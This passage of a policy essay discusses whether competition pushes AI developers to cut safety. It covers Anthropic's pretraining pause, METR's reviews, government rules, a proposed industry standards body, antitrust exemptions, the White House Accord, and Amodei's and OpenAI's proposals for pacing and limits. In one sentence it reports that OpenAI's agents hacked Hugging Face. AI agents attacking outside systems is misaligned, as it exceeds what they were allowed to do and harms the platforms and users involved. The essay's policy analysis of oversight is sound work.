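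When competitors are only a few months apart, six weeks is a substantial delay. The pause also went further than some observers had expected. A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had read the company's prospectus to mean that it would not slow down on its own. But outsiders cannot easily check how much the pause set Anthropic back. When StanislavKrym (2026) shared the announcement on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic would have spent those weeks anyway refining models it had already trained.

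The delay would count as part of a race to the top only if rivals also matched it, and the announcement is too recent to tell whether they will. OpenAI had paused training for two weeks earlier in the year (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*), but it did so after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That pause looks more like a response to OpenAI's own accident than to a competitor's example.

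The Next Web (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese company Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse, which made the model worse at hacking. A company that cared only about winning would have kept the material. But most paying customers would probably not miss the lost skill, so Moonshot may not have given up much.

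Competition also weakens one part of the race to the top. Amodei expects companies to improve public oversight by sharing detailed analyses of risk. The nonprofit evaluator METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could publish its main conclusions, but that Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence to avoid helping other developers go faster. The outside check still had some value. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

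### Whether governments' rules have converged

Smuha expected states' rules to become more alike, and their disclosure rules have. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act all call on developers of the most powerful models to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Smuha had described exporters asking their own governments to copy a foreign law, but here governments drew on a practice leading companies already followed, which probably made the rules easier for those companies to accept.

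A company required to publish a framework can still have much freedom over what goes into it. Anthropic now has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, calls it weaker than the company's main policy and says it has no binding provisions on models used only inside the company (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Amodei defends the framework as necessary for flexibility.

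Governments differ much more in their power to stop a dangerous model. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, 2026). But the EU has faced pressure to ease its rules. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, by up to 16 months as part of a drive to make European business more competitive.

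Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that US policy had shifted toward competitiveness and growth, and that discussion of safety had made little headway at the federal level. The states have led on regulation, and Lotz notes that politicians in Washington have debated overriding their laws. Yet on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department took one of the most forceful steps of any government when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

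The government held back its own country's leading models, so it was not putting speed above everything else. But it used a tool meant to keep technology out of foreign hands, so rivalry with other states may have encouraged the restriction. The episode also gave companies no general standard to follow.

Britain has not yet introduced a dedicated AI bill, though a parliamentary committee called for one in September 2026. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first. The delay could reflect a fear of losing business to less strict neighbors, or a belief that a national law could do little about models built mostly abroad.

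Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold analyze AI regulation in terms of competition between states, arbitrage (companies exploiting differences between countries' rules) and regulatory capture (companies gaining influence over the rules meant to restrain them). Anthropic's lobbying shows how hard it can be to tell ordinary advocacy from capture. Amodei says the company argued for a stronger SB 53 than California passed. The Future of Life Institute says Anthropic refused to back an earlier California bill until legislators had removed key provisions. More recently, the company shared a draft federal bill that Calvin says would override significant parts of state law. Amodei now wants any federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed. None of this lobbying depended on a threat to move abroad, the mechanism in the classic account of a regulatory race to the bottom.

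### Why the record does not settle the cause

Anthropic might have kept its promise in February 2026 if it had had no rivals, but nobody can know. But two of the reasons it gave, unclear tests and security standards that no company can meet alone, would have applied even without rivals. A monopolist would also have wanted revenue, which pausing would have reduced.

Blaming competitors is also a convenient excuse for weakening a safety commitment, because it makes a commercial decision look like a necessity and outsiders can rarely disprove it. The excuse may still be true, and Anthropic made a similar argument in its policy before it changed course. But a company's explanation for weakening its own commitment is weak evidence about the cause, especially when the company was free to write both the promise and the exceptions.

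Acts of restraint are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's delay protects a valuable model's weights from theft, which would be worth doing even if the company ignored public safety. Amodei announced the delay less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, while calls for new restrictions on AI were growing, so reputation and politics may have influenced the announcement. The public evidence is also skewed, because companies publicize their restraint and have an incentive to keep quiet about shortened tests.

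Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment does not fill this gap, because every player had a rival. A more informative comparison would follow one company over time to see whether it does less safety testing when a competitor is close behind than when it has a comfortable lead. That would require dated records of what the company tested, what it skipped and what it knew about its rivals, and most of those records are private.

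## Proposed remedies and the objections to them

Proposals for stopping a race to the bottom on AI safety differ mainly in how firmly they bind competitors. They range from measures that only help companies understand and trust each other to ones that would create a common rule for all of them.

### What companies can do without a binding agreement

Askell and colleagues proposed four strategies in 2019: correct false beliefs, share research, open AI development to oversight, and reward high standards.

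Companies may underestimate the danger, or focus so much on beating their rivals that they overlook what they would all lose in a disaster. They may also believe that their interests conflict more than they do. Public statements can help, because cooperation is easier to start when each company knows that the others share its concern. The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, for example, committed many signatories to avoiding an arms race. But signatories give up almost nothing by signing. Trust is also not enough when a company does better by being careless whatever its rival does, as in the first numerical example of the two-company game.

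Shared research changes the payoffs more directly. If companies solve a safety problem together, each can be careful at less cost, and each learns what the others are working on. Askell and colleagues found little active collaboration in 2019, partly because companies had trouble separating research from product plans. In November 2025 OpenAI was still calling on the leading developers to agree on safety principles and share their safety research.

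Openness lets a company show that it is keeping its word. It can explain why it released a model, let outsiders visit, or pay people who find faults. Askell and colleagues suggest opening up step by step, so that no company risks much at any stage. Amodei has since gone further by calling for embedded evaluators, independent assessors with roughly an employee's access, and Anthropic has begun working with some. But rivals could exploit what a company reveals. Askell and colleagues reply that trust doesn't require full openness, since a company can withhold private data and commercially sensitive code and still let others check how it works.

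Rewards and penalties can be social, financial or legal, or can involve something AI companies particularly want, such as early access to the newest computing hardware. Companies could also agree in advance to share the winner's profits, which would make losing less costly. According to Askell and colleagues, three of the four strategies improve all five factors in their game (trust, shared upside, low exposure, low advantage and shared downside), and the fourth, openness, improves four of them. The factors are therefore little help in deciding which strategy to try first.

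An industry can also police itself, with mixed results. The American nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects plants and spreads good practice, while chemical companies have a program called Responsible Care. Askell and colleagues report that experts generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. They suggest this may be because it works under an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that can oversee it and impose sanctions. Without sanctions, a company can join, benefit from the program's reputation and still gain by cutting corners. The comparison covers only two industries, and nuclear operators may also have had a stronger shared interest in safety, because one reactor accident can turn the public against all of them.

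In 2018, OpenAI made a more unusual promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if one came close to building artificial general intelligence first. In the two-company game, such a promise lowers a careful leader's exposure, because the leader need not fear that OpenAI will overtake it by taking more risks. Askell and colleagues mention the promise as a way to avoid a harmful race between close competitors. But the promise is hardest to apply in a close race, since several companies may each believe that they are the careful one, and OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival qualifies.

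### Agreements between companies

In September 2026, The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had been discussing a standards body for the industry. On September 15, OpenAI confirmed the work, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI is modeled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers, as Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

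Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly working to set up an AI safety standards body, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构* (2026). The body would support outside safety tests before release, write rules for reporting incidents, set qualifications for auditors, and turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific standards.

Common standards and competent auditors would give each company more reason to believe that its rivals are careful, but they would reduce the gain from cheating only if the body could punish its members. FINRA can fine or expel brokers, and it works under a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Without such backing, the AI body could resemble Responsible Care more than the nuclear scheme. The companies had considered a partnership with the government, but that plan stalled, so a purely private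 body may have been the only kind available. Not every rival supports the proposed body. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Hadas Gold, 2026) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had advised President Trump against the idea.

### Why safety cooperation can look like collusion

Antitrust law bars competitors from agreeing to restrict supply. Suppose three AI companies agree to hold back their new models for three months of extra testing. Customers would wait longer, and none of the three could win business by releasing first. A cartel that restricts supply to protect its profits would have the same effects.

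Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* warns that courts could therefore treat a joint delay as illegal in itself, without considering the companies' reasons. Even if a court did weigh the agreement's benefits, it might count only benefits to competition. The Supreme Court took this approach in 1978, when it refused to let a society of engineers defend a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids endangered the public.

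Antitrust experts disagree about how much antitrust law hinders safety cooperation between AI companies. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of anonymous expert opinions, most contributors opposed a formal exemption for AI companies. Several thought courts could already tell narrow safety cooperation from a disguised cartel, and one suggested that a standard-setting organization could work within existing law. The most common view was that the government should leave the law unchanged but issue guidance, for example by telling companies in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan.

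Just Security replies that such answers often take months, and that guidance from federal agencies would not stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, testified that antitrust concerns had already kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation, the training of one model on a stronger model's outputs. In a precedent from cybersecurity, federal agencies declared in 2014 that antitrust law should not block the sharing of information about threats, but companies remained unsure until Congress enacted an exemption the following year.

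Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a similar exemption for AI on July 23, 2026. Their U.S. Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would work as follows:

- Companies could share information and help each other to deal with listed dangers. These include theft of models by China and other named states, help with building weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, and loss of human control over AI.
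- Companies could agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI, provided that they first told the Justice Department in writing which danger they were addressing and what they planned to restrict.
- If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and with practically no other purpose.
- The government could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the listed dangers overall.

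Companies would have to notify the Justice Department but would not need its permission, and the bill would keep their notices from the public. The exemption for sharing information explicitly excludes price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts. The bill does not repeat this exclusion for joint delays, where the main protection is the requirement that companies act only to reduce the listed dangers. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Senator Adam Schiff's office lists all these practices as remaining illegal, without distinguishing between sharing information and joint delays.

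Senators also tried to put a narrow antitrust exemption into the annual defense bill (Ashley Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Neither route would punish a company for breaking an agreement or force one to slow down. An exemption would mainly help companies that already want to coordinate their pace but need to know that the others will too, which is the situation in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model.

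Some critics think large companies want to shut out competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". One of the Chamber's contributors pointed out that companies have long used safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition. In AI, the largest developers could write testing rules that only they can afford. A joint delay is less clearly a way to shut out newcomers, because it would give them time to catch up.

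Just Security answers that the bill would help small developers too, since none of them belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, and that the burden of proof would make abuse unlikely. But the article was written by people who contributed to the bill through the Law Reform Institute, so it is not neutral. Another option is to apply rules only to models above a certain level of capability, which OpenAI supports for national law. This would spare most small companies, though not a start-up that caught up with the leaders.

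### The White House Accord

Government involvement has brought in companies that the standards body might not reach. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027. Amodei writes that the accord also advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators.

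Auditors could help companies trust one another's safety claims. They would be more useful if the standards came first, since an auditor hired in December may have no agreed standards for judging a company until the end of January.

The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, so a company that misses a deadline mainly risks its reputation and its standing with the government. That standing matters because the government can make a company withdraw models, as the Commerce Department did to Anthropic with two models in June. But the White House has not said that it would use such powers to enforce the accord. The accord also sets no limit on speed, so Gan concludes that it will not slow the race. OpenAI has written that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments".

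### Laws that would bind every company

On November 30, 2026, Amodei and OpenAI each published a proposal for common rules. Amodei's five principles are for legislation:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.
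3. All frontier companies would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. For an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, companies could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A qualified agency could extend this wait.
5. Models that reached certain levels of capability could go ahead only if safety and security had improved to match.

The wait would limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. Companies already do this to a modest extent, for example by having models write code that filters training data. Amodei wants to prevent the extreme case, in which each model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding. A legally required wait would lower a careful company's risk of falling behind, because its rivals would have to wait too, and penalties would reduce what they could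 gain by cheating.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how long a delay this would cause. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used. In the group's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the arrival of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and they apply to a rule that starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement, however small. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so companies might avoid much of the delay by improving their models in small steps.

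Lifland considers the wait promising but too short. Anthropic's experimental 14-day version would delay the same two milestones by about 2 and 4 weeks, respectively, if it stayed in place throughout the period of rapid progress. The company's six-week training delay gains only 2 or 3 days, though Lifland thinks that estimate is slightly low.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported that OpenAI wants AI companies to agree on such limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up. The limit could rise as safety methods and regulation improved, according to 新浪网's *美国两大AI公司发文警示超级智能* (2026), a Chinese summary of proposals from OpenAI and another US company. Developers would have to prove before each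 new level that their safeguards were adequate, with stricter proof required at higher levels. OpenAI also thinks technology companies should not decide by themselves how far AI may surpass people.

Both proposals depend on tests that can show how capable and how dangerous a model is. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause partly because its tests often could not settle this. Lifland expects disputes over which models the government should block for the same reason, but still wants it to have that power because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh risks to the public against benefits to themselves. Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, and computing power is easier to measure than danger.

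Congress has not adopted either proposal. Stanton (2026) wrote in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans, but this could change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Even then, a bill could meet resistance from the White House.

### China and the problem of checking compliance

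An American law would not bind Chinese companies. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. Meserole testified that the lead had once been 12 to 18 months but distillation had helped cut it to 4 to 6 months. Lifland would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing to China.

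Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he wants the United States to work with China on AI safety while keeping its controls on chip exports, and has praised the White House for arranging a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Much of the disagreement is about how long safety research needs. The American lead might allow a few extra months, particularly if companies could work together against distillation, but domestic rules alone cannot provide years.

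Britain has proposed a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026) that Britain would seek the compact during its G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the compact could reach the countries that matter most to the race. But the announced topics do not include a limit on the speed of AI development, and a group that large may agree only on terms loose enough for its most reluctant members to accept.

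A limit on speed would also require countries to detect cheating quickly, since in Fudenberg and Koh's model pacing can collapse if it takes too long to see what a rival is doing. Askell and colleagues note that some parties have resisted strict rules on autonomous weapons because they could not reliably monitor each other. Amodei's waiting period would be especially hard to check across borders, because a company could break it without releasing anything. Embedded evaluators might catch this at home, but the United States and China are unlikely to give each other's inspectors employee-level access to their leading AI companies. Computing power is easier to monitor from outside, since large data centers need buildings, chips and a lot of electricity. But inspectors could count every chip and still not know whether the chips were serving customers or training the next model.
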